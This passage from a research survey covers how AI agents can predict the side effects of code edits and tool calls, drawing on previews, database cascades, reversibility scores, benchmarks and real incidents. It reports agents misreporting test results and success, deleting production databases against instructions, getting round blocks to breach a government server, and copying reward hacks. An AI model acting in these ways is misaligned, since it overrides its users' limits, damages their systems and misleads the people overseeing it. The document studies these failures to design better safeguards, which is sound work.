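Even an agent that finds the right test may ignore the result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 that saw a login-related test fail and correctly attributed the failure to its own change. It then ran a shorter set of tests that skipped the failing one and reported that the tests had passed, without mentioning the failure. A test map would not have prevented this, because it only lists which tests to run. The program that runs the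 agent could prevent it by running those tests itself and rejecting the patch until they pass.

### Why code is the favourable case

Source code suits impact analysis unusually well because it is readable. A parser can build a graph of a project without running it, and an agent can open any file the analysis flags and judge whether the dependency is real. *StateHarness* relies on the agent to make that judgment. Its search returns only candidates, and the agent has to update each relevant one or record why no change is needed.

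Many projects also have tests, each of which records some behaviour that a programmer wanted to keep. Tests therefore partly show whether anybody would mind a change, which impact sets leave open. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from well-maintained projects with thorough tests, and Alonso and colleagues caution that TDAD may do less well where tests are sparse. Its map would be empty in a project with no tests.

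Finally, a coding agent can try an edit, see tests fail and undo it before anyone else has used the code. Even a rough prediction can therefore be useful if it points to something worth checking. An agent about to cancel a customer's order usually has no test to run first, so it has to rely much more on the prediction.

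## Predicting what a tool call will change

Agents also make tool calls, which are requests to outside systems whose code the agent cannot read, such as a database, an email service or an airline's booking system. An agent that edits a function can look up its callers, but when it calls a tool named cancel_order, it usually sees only the tool's name, a short description and a list of inputs. The program that cancels the order runs on somebody else's computer.

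The effect of a tool call also depends on live data. Deleting one customer might remove a single database row, while deleting another also removes hundreds of orders. Both calls run the same source code, so a graph of its dependencies could not show this difference. Other people using the system can also change what the call will affect between the prediction and the action.

Without a dependency graph, an agent can still get a prediction from the system's own preview, a prewritten description of the tool's effects, or a language model.

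### Previews

Terraform, a program for managing servers, databases and other computing infrastructure, can work out a change and show it without making it. Users write a configuration that describes the infrastructure they want, and Terraform makes the real infrastructure match. The command "terraform plan" shows what Terraform would do. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a page from the company that makes Terraform, describes three steps:

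1. Read the current condition of the real servers and databases, and bring Terraform's own record of them up to date.
2. Compare the configuration with this recorded state.
3. List the actions that would make the infrastructure match the configuration.

For a small company, the comparison might look like this:

| Resource | In the configuration | In the recorded state | Planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
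| Web server | 4 GB of memory | 2 GB of memory | Change |
| Database | Yes | Yes | None |
| Backup server | Yes | No | Create |
| Test server | No | Yes | Delete |

If somebody removes the test server from the configuration by mistake, the plan lists the deletion before it happens. The plan is a predicted impact set, and it should have few false alarms because the same program makes the plan and carries it out.

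The plan can still be wrong. HashiCorp warns that other people may change the infrastructure after Terraform makes the plan, so users should check the final plan again before applying it. Users can also skip the first step to save time, but Terraform then ignores outside changes, and the plan may be incomplete or incorrect. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains that Terraform also uses the recorded state to match real objects to entries in the configuration. If the record of the database went missing, Terraform would not recognize the existing database and would plan to create another.

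### What a deletion takes with it

Databases seldom offer a plan, but they often contain enough information to make one. A database stores data in tables, and a row in one table can refer to a row in another, as an appointment refers to a person. If the designer declared this link, the database also has a rule for what happens to the appointment when somebody deletes the person. Supabase's *Cascade Deletes* lists five:

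| Rule | Effect of deleting the person |
|---|---|
| CASCADE | The database deletes the appointment too |
| RESTRICT | The database refuses to delete the person |
| NO ACTION | Much the same as RESTRICT, but the check can wait until the end of a group of changes |
| SET NULL | The appointment stays, with its link to the person left empty |
| SET DEFAULT | The appointment stays, with its link set to a default value |

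The PostgreSQL wiki's *Referential Integrity Tutorial & Hacking the Referential Integrity tables* gives an example with two people. Deleting Maria removes her appointment and then Maria herself. Deleting Jeff fails because the link between people and tasks has a stricter rule, which blocks the whole deletion even though the deletion would cascade to his appointments as it did to Maria's.

An agent with permission to read the tables could predict this. It would look up which tables link to the row's table, find the rows that refer to the row, apply each link's rule, and repeat the search from each row that a cascade would delete. This resembles the backwards search of a call graph but should give fewer false alarms, because a cascade always deletes the linked rows unless another rule blocks it. The search still misses links that nobody declared, such as a customer's email address copied into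 a separate mailing list.

The agent has to do this search in advance, because the database may not report what it removed. Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key Constraint*, an older documentation page, advises caution with cascades because they do not list the objects they drop or update.

Databases can group changes into a transaction, which can be cancelled as a whole. A programmer can therefore make a deletion, see what disappeared and cancel it. An agent can do this only if its tool allows it. *Can You Undo It?* tested a tool for SQLite, a widely used database, and found that it made each update permanent before returning a result, so an agent could not see an update's effects and then cancel it.

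### Scoring the way back

Most tools have no preview, and an agent can't search a database it has no permission to read. Instead, a person can describe in advance what each tool does. *POLAR*, published in October 2026, uses such descriptions to assess whether an agent could undo an action. For each tool that changes something, a person records one or more of five relations. The examples come from airline customer service.

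| Relation | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes the action | None at the airline | w |
| Bounded | The same tool can undo the action while some condition holds | Changing the baggage on a reservation | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensating | Another action makes up for it at a cost | Changing flights and paying the difference in price | w × (1 − loss) |
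| Consuming | The action uses up something irreplaceable | Spending a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External | The effect leaves the system | Emailing a certificate to a customer | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the description, greater than 0 and at most 1, and the loss reflects the cost of the remedy. No airline action exactly reverses another, because even rebooking the same trip after a cancellation produces a new reservation number.

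Before a tool call runs, POLAR rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far. It then works backwards through the proposed actions, looks for a way to undo each one, and scores the sequence by its lowest-scoring step. POLAR blocks the call if this score is below 0.80 or if it cannot find a way to undo all the actions.

Say an agent wants to add a bag to a reservation and then change the flights. To undo this, it would first change the flights back and then remove the bag. The bag scores 0.99. If the confidence for the flight change is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, that step scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The sequence therefore scores 0.81, just enough to go ahead. If the agent also wants to email the customer a certificate, the score drops to 0 and POLAR blocks the call. (POLAR's tests did produce scores of 0.99 and 0.81, but the split of 0.81 into confidence and loss is made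 up.)

Using the weakest step's score suits a gate that either allows or blocks an action, but it would make a poor impact penalty. Ten flight changes in a row, each with its own fee, would still score 0.81. POLAR also adds up the losses, which is closer to an impact penalty, but it uses the total only to choose between ways to return to the earlier state.

The researchers tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with six fairly small or inexpensive models. The table gives the change in average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same agent without a gate.

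| Model | Airline | Shop | Phone company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

Reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. The losses were largest for the two best agents at the shop, where the calls POLAR blocked most often were returns and exchanges. These are hard to reverse, but they may also be what the customer asked for, which a reversibility score doesn't take into account.

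Even at the airline, the scoring may explain little of the gains. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, the researchers switched off every relation except exact inverses. The airline has none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Perhaps this weak agent's changes were so often wrong that blocking nearly all of them helped. The reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so none of these figures show how much harm POLAR prevented.

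### Reversibility classes

*Can You Undo It?* (November 2026) proposes a simpler description. Each tool gets one of five classes, and each class has a suggested policy.

| Class | Can anyone undo it? | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | There is nothing to undo | Viewing changes in Git, a version control system | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Committing changes in Git | Act, then notify a person |
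| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Only with a person's help or unlimited effort | Clearing the list of changes ready to commit | Ask every time |
| R4 | No | Running a query that alters a database | Never act without a person's authorization |

The class can depend on the inputs. A tool starts with the class of its most serious use, and rules can lower it for narrow, clearly harmless uses. These rules need care because, for example, a database query that begins with SELECT appears only to read data but can call functions that change it. A tool that nobody has described counts as R4.

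The paper includes draft classes for 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. About 62% of the tools are classed as R0 and 21% as R4. The accuracy of these classes is uncertain. One author reviewed a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and agreed with the draft on only 75. For 67 of the other 73, the reviewer chose a more serious class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might already have seen a change.

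MCP has its own labels, which let a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive, for example. When the researchers converted these labels into reversibility classes, 118 of 481 tools got a different class from the one in the draft, partly because no combination of the labels produces R2.

The paper also tested whether the promised ways back work, and several failed once somebody else had used the system:

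- **Files.** An agent edited a file, and then a colleague edited another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy undid the agent's edit but also erased the colleague's. A merge that compared all three versions removed only the agent's edit.
- **Git.** A colleague made a commit after the agent's. The usual command for undoing the last commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.
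- **Databases.** An agent created a table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table made the database look exactly as it had at the start, but the new row was gone.

The file test also shows why the baseline matters. A penalty based on differences between the restored file and the original would be zero, but the missing paragraph would show up in a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

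Whether an action can be reversed sometimes depends on details that a tool's description is unlikely to mention. The researchers typed text into web pages, closed the tabs and reopened them. Chromium and Firefox restored text in a plain text box, but Safari did not. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three browsers. The right class for "close tab" therefore depended on the browser and the page.

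### Declaring what a tool touches

POLAR and the reversibility classes describe how hard an action is to undo, but they don't list what it changes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* gives each tool a footprint that specifies which data the tool reads and writes, and this is the closest thing to an impact set. In the paper's simulated office, the tool for updating a calendar event reads and writes that one event, while the tool for finding events reads all of them.

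An analysis can use footprints to build a small dependency graph of tool calls. Moving event 7 can affect any later call that reads event 7 or searches all events, but not one that reads the contact list. If the agent doesn't yet know which event it will update, the analysis must assume it could be any of them.

Each tool also has one of four effect types. A pure tool only calculates, a read tool looks something up, a write tool makes a change that the agent can correct later, and a destructive tool makes one that the agent can't undo. Sending an email counts as destructive even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because people will have read it.

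The paper used these declarations to train a small model, Qwen3-4B. Before training, the model took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 office tasks, and it changed something unrelated in 10% of the tasks. Training on examples that followed the rules raised its success rate from 53% to 99%. In harder office tasks, violations such as unconfirmed deletions and repeated writes fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task.

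The training was less successful at teaching caution with new tools. In an online shop that the model had never seen, its success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but it lost much of its habit of asking for confirmation before destructive actions. According to the paper, the model had learned to associate confirmation with the names of particular tools. Including the effects in the tool descriptions helped only a little.

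Somebody has to write the declarations, and the documentation often doesn't help. In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) examined 128 functions from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a popular test of tool use. The functions operate simulated services such as a file system, a trading account and a travel agency. None of the functions is described as deleting, sending or paying for anything.

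Kovalenko and Redchych therefore worked out each function's effects by running it in many situations and comparing the service's data before and after. They classified 79 functions that never changed the data as reads and the 49 that did as writes. Like recording a program's tests, this method depends on which situations somebody tried. It also needs a copy of the service where mistakes do no harm.

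The comparison didn't show which writes were destructive, so two people and two language models judged that separately. They disagreed about 11 of the 49. For example, only the models counted overwriting a file as deleting data. Kovalenko and Redchych cautiously counted a write as destructive if any of the four judged it destructive, which gave 24 destructive functions.

Telling agents about these effects by adding the declarations to the function descriptions made no measurable difference. The average score of eight models moved by at most 1.9 points, and unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Nobody had instructed the models to use the information, so an explicit rule might have worked better. For now, declarations look more useful to a program that checks an agent's calls than to the agent itself.

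### Asking a language model

A language model can make a prediction about any tool, even one without a preview or a useful description. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind from 2023, used a language model to simulate tools. When an agent "sent" an email or "transferred" money, the model made up a plausible result. This let researchers find risky behaviour without real consequences, but the real tool might have produced a different result.

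*GLOBEBENCH* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models correctly predict the result of an action. Its 1,632 items are based on software, business systems, games, science and customer conversations. In each item, the model sees the history of an interaction and one final action, and must predict how the system will respond. The researchers ran the action on the real software or simulator to get the correct answer.

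GPT-6 Astra did best of the 20 models tested, getting 49.6% of the items right, and 631 items were not solved by any model. Grok 4.6 came second with 28.1%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 26.4% even though it refused to answer 41% of the items, mostly because of safeguards against cyberattacks.

Saban and colleagues use the term "impact radius" for how far an action's effects reach. Success seems to drop sharply when an action changes something it doesn't name, averaging 5.1% on these items compared with 43.5% on items where the action changes nothing. The results look very different in an appendix, because the researchers measured the radius of some items and only assumed it for others. The table gives the average success rate for each group, with the number of items in brackets.

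| What the action changes | All items | Radius measured | Radius assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.5% | 43.5% (552) | none |
| One thing it names | 27.1% | 49.2% (18) | 0.7% (15) |
| Several things it names | 27.5% | 36.9% (44) | 0% (15) |
| Something it does not name | 5.1% | 51.9% (24) | 3.9% (953) |

Where the researchers compared the system before and after the action, models did at least as well on unnamed effects as on anything else. The 5.1% is therefore not good evidence that unnamed effects are hard to predict, though with only 24 such items, this result doesn't show that they are easy either.

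Almost all the items with an assumed radius are long audits, which are difficult for other reasons. In one, the model must work out which requests a business system would approve. The answer depends on a number that changes 49 times over 720 turns and never appears in the history, so the model has to keep track of it. For the first request, GPT-6 Astra worked out the correct value, 89. Grok 4.6 got 262, then applied all the rules correctly to that wrong value. One wrong value in an audit counts as a complete failure.

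A shorter item shows a mistake that an agent could easily make on a live system. In a game with a limit on crafting, Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that the next attempt would succeed, but the player had already used up the quota, which the game had set eleven turns earlier. The prediction was reasonable based on the last action alone.

GlobeBench is easier than real work in one important way, because Saban and colleagues kept only items where the history contains everything needed for the answer. In real work, an agent about to delete Jeff's record might not know that Jeff has unfinished tasks, and it would need to look them up in the database because it could not infer them by reasoning.

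It is also unclear whether agents benefit from making their own predictions. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, tested this in a text-based household game. At 1,590 points in the game, a model rated four possible actions, with or without a prediction of what each would do. Seeing the true outcomes raised the share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points for all three models, but seeing their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points.

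The predictions were most often wrong about whether the action would work at all. The smallest model, Llama-8B, predicted success for 86% of the actions that failed. The larger models did better, but mainly on actions they would have rejected anyway. Predictions from a stronger model raised Llama-8B's accuracy by 5 points.

Over complete games, one of the larger models did benefit from its own predictions, which raised its success rate from 81.3% to 90.3% even though about two thirds of the objects it predicted were not there. Reminding it of its earlier observations instead produced two thirds of that gain, so the predictions seem to have worked mostly as reminders. Bad guesses in the game only waste steps, but an agent working on a customer's account would need better predictions. A preview from the system, where one exists, is closer to the true outcomes that helped at every decision.

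### How often agents do more than asked

Side effects of tool calls are common enough in ordinary office work to be worth predicting. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorized. They then ran 11 models from early 2026 and looked for changes outside the list:

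unauthorized changes = changes the agent made − changes the user authorized

The agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs and made at least one unauthorized change in 15.2%. Of the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. About half of the runs with unauthorized changes had effects visible outside the organization, such as an email to a customer.

Agents made unwanted changes most often when the request was ambiguous. In one task, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Agents were instructed to ask in such cases, but they changed something anyway in 38.8% of runs. In the other tasks, where the request was clear, they made unwanted changes in 8.4% of runs. A typical mistake was to reply to a customer about an outage, as requested, and then also comment on the internal ticket.

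Agents also made unauthorized changes more often when the target was connected to other data, as one would expect if side effects spread along dependencies. They did so in 22% of runs where the target belonged to something larger, such as a recurring meeting or an email thread, in 21% of runs where related records existed in another tool, and in 9% of runs where the target stood alone.

The models differed much more in their side effects than in their success. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both achieved the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorized changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Rates of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

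The researchers also tried two remedies on 115 of the tasks. Telling the agents to get confirmation before acting cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% for the three models tested, but lowered the share of goals achieved by 13 to 17 percentage points. Telling them to produce a preview of each change lowered that share less, but clearly reduced unauthorized changes for only one model. Unlike a Terraform plan, a preview written by an agent can only contain what the agent expects.

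Kovalenko and Redchych's CAREFUL-Bench counts unrequested destructive calls in conversations from the Berkeley leaderboard. The original test ignores extra calls if the final data is correct. When Kovalenko and Redchych also disallowed unrequested destructive calls and duplicate writes, the score of Llama-xLAM-2-8B, a small model trained to use tools, fell from 77% to 62.5% on the basic set of 200 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score fell only from 71.5% to 69%, which put it first.

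The small model made 48 unrequested destructive calls in those conversations, and Sonnet made 17. The small model made 104 such calls in another set, where a function the task required was missing for part of the conversation. Models often used a destructive function in place of the missing one instead of reporting the problem.

Agents in these tests almost never asked for permission. Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points when Kovalenko and Redchych added a scripted user who would answer questions, but it mostly asked for missing details. Across all four sets, 712 conversations required a destructive call, and no model completed more than six of them with every destructive call confirmed.

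### Unauthorized is not the same as affected

SABench compares the agent's changes with a list of permitted ones, and CAREFUL-Bench compares the agent's calls with those of a reference solution. Neither benchmark counts everything that happened as a result of the agent's actions, so their correct answers are not actual impact sets.

In the PostgreSQL example, deleting Maria's record also deletes her appointment. If the user had asked to delete her record, the call would be on SABench's list and in CAREFUL-Bench's reference solution, so neither benchmark would count any unrequested changes. But the actual impact set also includes her appointment, which the user may not have wanted to lose.

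SABench counts a harmless extra comment on an internal ticket as unauthorized, just as it does an email to the wrong customer, although it separately records which changes outsiders can see. CAREFUL-Bench counts calls by function, so an agent that deletes the wrong file instead of the right one adds nothing to the count of unrequested destructive calls. The agent would instead fail the check of the final data.

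Lists of permitted changes still distinguish side effects from the changes a task called for, which impact sets do not. SABench's researchers drew that line by hand for every task, and it is sometimes debatable. Three people who had not worked on the paper reviewed a sample of changes. Where most of them reached a clear verdict, it matched the benchmark's in 72 of 78 cases. They could not agree on some of the other changes in the sample.

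Researchers could combine the two kinds of evidence. CAREFUL-Bench's scorer already saves a service's data after every call, and Saban and colleagues compared the data before and after an action to measure the impact radius of 638 items. Such a comparison gives the actual impact set within the simulator, and removing the changes the task required would leave the side effects. None of these benchmarks scores a model's prediction of everything a call will change against the actual impact set, so they provide no precision or recall for tool calls to compare with the figures for source code.

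## Effects that dependency models leave out

An impact analysis can predict an effect only if its model has a link that leads to it. In source code, the missing links are mostly calls that a tool can't detect, while on a live system they run through passwords, records, other organizations' servers and people. Nobody seems to have measured what share of agents' side effects spread through missing links, so the best evidence comes from a few well-documented incidents and two sets of experiments. The table sorts these cases by the link a model would have needed and who could have supplied it before the agent acted.

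| Missing link | Example | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| From a credential to what it permits, and from a disk to its backups | An agent deletes a rental software company's database | The hosting company, and customers who checked |
| From a command to the servers listed in a separate file | An agent destroys a course website | The owner, or an agent that read the file |
| From a timed-out request to its eventual effect | Agents charge customers twice in a simulation | The service that received the request |
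| From a web request to an undiscovered security flaw | An agent breaches a government portal | Apparently nobody |
| From an agent's work to the responses of others | Agents copy one another's cheating | Nobody for certain, because the others had not yet responded |

### Credentials and backups

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

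In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that an AI agent found an access token (a password that programs use) in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not realize that it could also delete data. The agent sent a single request, which deleted the production database that customers relied on within nine seconds.

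The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane restored the database from a three-month-old copy. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and found that the rental companies had no record of them. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were missing from the restored database, but Stripe, the company's payment provider, was still billing them.

Railway's account differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also explains that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*,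 reports that both companies confirmed the recovery. However, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

A call graph of the booking software would have shown none of the links that mattered here. One was between the volume and the production environment. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one fits the events. Another link was between the volume and its backups. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

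The link from the token to its powers determines whether the agent can carry out the deletion, but it doesn't change what the deletion would affect.

How a deletion was requested also mattered. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through the website, but a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately.

### A command that depended on a file

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, its founder, Alexey Grigorev (posting as alexeyondata), describes how an agent destroyed the course platform on 26 February 2026. He was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to add a new website to the Terraform configuration that already managed the platform.

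Terraform records which servers and databases it manages in a state file, which was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without that file, Terraform's plan was to create everything again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

The serious damage came during the cleanup. Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicates, then fetched the old Terraform folder so the agent could compare the two sets. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It had been deleting duplicates one at a time, but then switched to "terraform destroy" because that seemed cleaner.

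According to HashiCorp's *Destroy infrastructure*, this command removes everything in the state file and nothing else. It should have removed only duplicates with the newer file, but it ran with the old one and removed the live database, its network and the rest of the platform, including two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it a day later.

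The missing state file therefore caused only the duplicates. By the time the agent destroyed the platform, the file was back and accurate. No one could have recognized the danger from the command alone, because the same command would have been harmless a little earlier.

### Predictions that nobody used

Terraform's preview could have shown this loss in advance, but Grigorev's timeline mentions a command with automatic approval, and Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* lists skipped permission prompts among the causes. Claude had also advised keeping the two websites separate, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

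An agent may cause a side effect because it failed to predict it or because it failed to use the prediction. To tell which, we can ask whether the agent would still have acted if it had been given a complete and correct impact set just beforehand. If so, a better dependency model would not have helped.

The clearest example comes from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. By Lemkin's account, he had forbidden any further changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. Predicting the immediate effect hardly mattered, because it is obvious without a dependency graph that deleting a database removes its data. But the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which could have made things worse if he had believed it.

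In the PocketOS case, a correct impact set might well have stopped the agent by showing that the deletion would affect the production database and its backups rather than a staging volume. But the agent's instructions already forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, and the agent deleted a volume, which is worse than most of those commands, without being asked to delete anything.

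An impact penalty could help when a prediction exists but goes unused, because it lowers the value of an action whether or not anyone reads the prediction. At Replit, a large enough weight on the live database might have been enough to stop the agent. At PocketOS, a penalty based on the agent's own guess would have been small, because the agent assumed it was acting on a staging volume.

### Requests with an unknown outcome

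Sometimes an agent can't find out what its last action did. Suppose it asks a payment service to charge a customer and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, or the reply may have been lost after the service made the charge. If the agent tries again, the customer may pay twice.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. The services failed in controlled ways, and a hidden ledger recorded every effect. Nearly all the tasks told the agent to perform each action exactly once.

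In simple cases, where a service carried out a request but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. The two weaker models duplicated it in 18%. Even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice.

Better reasoning can't fully solve the problem of requests still in progress. Li's proof compares two situations:

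1. A charge times out at noon. In one situation, the service never received the request. In the other, the request is in a queue and will go through at 12:10.
2. The agent checks the account at 12:05. It finds no charge in either case.
3. If the agent always finishes its task, it must eventually send the request again when the first one was lost. Suppose it does so at 12:05.
4. Everything it has seen is identical in the other situation, so it sends the request again there too. At 12:10 the original charge also goes through.

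Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a program that waited two minutes before checking did every action exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited an hour did so in 84% of runs, and the average run took almost 50 simulated minutes.

The better solution is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with a request. The service carries out only one request per key, so the agent can safely repeat a request with the same key. Li compared keys with a guard, a program that looked up how to check each kind of action and ran that check before allowing a repeat. The guard also attached keys wherever a service accepted them. The table shows how often four of the models duplicated an action.

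| What happened to the first request | Ordinary services | With the guard | With keys for every action | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply was lost | 9% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Carried out, but the service reported an error | 21% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Still in progress | 61% | 68% | 9% | 7% |
| Delivered twice | 74% | 74% | 7% | 0% |

The guard is a good test of what extra information about tools can achieve. It eliminated duplicates when checking could reveal what had happened, but some remained when that information did not exist yet.

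A designer would need to know what share of timed-out charges are still in progress to weight a penalty for retrying by the probability of a duplicate charge. That share could come only from the service's own records. Li's figures can't provide it because the experiment caused the failures deliberately. Agents' reports would also be unreliable, since agents reported success in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

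Recognizing the uncertainty helped the strongest models avoid duplicate actions. When a service offered no way to check, they usually asked a human operator and duplicated 13% of actions. When they could check, they trusted the result and duplicated about 30%.

### Other owners' systems

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The Australian Prime Minister's *Press conference* (2026) explains that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to research public spending on medicine. After being blocked repeatedly, the agent looked for other ways to get the information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the agent lacked the safeguards that public models usually have, and that it had first tried to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

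The agent then found a flaw that let it run commands on the Medicare server without a password. According to OpenAI's email to the Australian government, it read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or deleted anything.

To predict the breach, a model of this system would have needed a link from the public web page to the server's internal files, but apparently nobody knew that such a link existed. Services Australia, which runs the site, took four days after opening OpenAI's email to confirm the flaw, even though the email described it and the agency had access to its own server. Once the agent had found the flaw, its next actions were predictable. It created a test file, which is a deliberate way to find out what one can do, so the problem by then was whether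 the agent had permission to act.

A penalty that counts changes would also have been small for this breach, because the only reported change to the server was one small file. The agent mostly read files, which does not alter them but cannot be undone once somebody has the information. Attainable utility preservation might do better, since it also penalizes gains in ability, and the agent had gained the ability to run instructions on a government server. But the designer would have to choose auxiliary goals that this ability helps with, and the agent would have to estimate the ability's value on a server it had never seen.

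The breach's largest consequences came from how people responded to it. The prime minister confronted OpenAI's chief executive, set up a taskforce and referred the incident to a parliamentary committee. Part of the anger was about OpenAI's delay, since the company had documented the breach by 12 August but did not notify the government until 10 September, and then only through an inbox for tips from the public. An impact analysis of the agent's actions could not have predicted how the company would behave three months later.

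### Responses from people and other agents

An agent can harm a person without damaging any system. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) relays a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant got around the limit on how early customers could book and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not put the customer back. A map of the gym's database would show one deleted row, but not that the row was someone's place in a queue.

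Other agents respond to an agent's actions too, and researchers can study those responses in controlled experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed. Vaid told the agents not to write code just to satisfy a test and to report any task they could not complete. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

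Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. When agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

A dependency graph could easily include the link from a submission to the teammates who read it, but predicting what those teammates will do is hard. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, but when Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Claude Opus 5.5, that model reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Small differences in the instructions also mattered. When lone agents read a sentence saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such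 sentence.

Agents' behaviour was no easier to predict in larger networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from the honest agents kept that share to 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

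Counting the agents within reach of the planted cheater would also have missed many of the early cases. Excluding the planted agents, each network had 191 agents, and about 21 of them (11%) were early cases. Only six agents had the planted cheater as a neighbour, so most of the 21 probably started cheating without seeing another agent cheat. Seeing honest teammates fail may be one reason. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none of those with an empty record. Few designers would have thought to include this effect in a model.

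These experiments involved one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they can't show how often cheating would spread at a real company. They do show that responses along the same kind of link can range from almost universal to nonexistent.

### What a larger graph would repair

An obvious reply is that these incidents call for larger graphs. Meidani extended a dependency graph to build files and artwork, and a designer could also add credentials, servers, backups and the flow of data between companies. For PocketOS, the graph would need links like these:

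- token → production volume (permission to delete)
- production volume → its backups
- production volume → database → booking software
- database → Stripe's customer list

A search from the proposed deletion would then find the database, the backups and the booking software, as well as Stripe, where customers could keep paying for accounts that no longer existed.

Before an agent starts work, the same graph could show how much damage it might do. Suppose a Railway account has two projects, each with a staging volume and a production volume. A token for the whole account can delete all four volumes, a token for one project can delete two, and a token for one project's staging environment can delete only one. If PocketOS had checked every token the agent could read, it would have found that the one for web addresses could delete production data. It could then have replaced that token with a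 narrower one. This is more reliable than a penalty because it works even if the agent guesses wrong.

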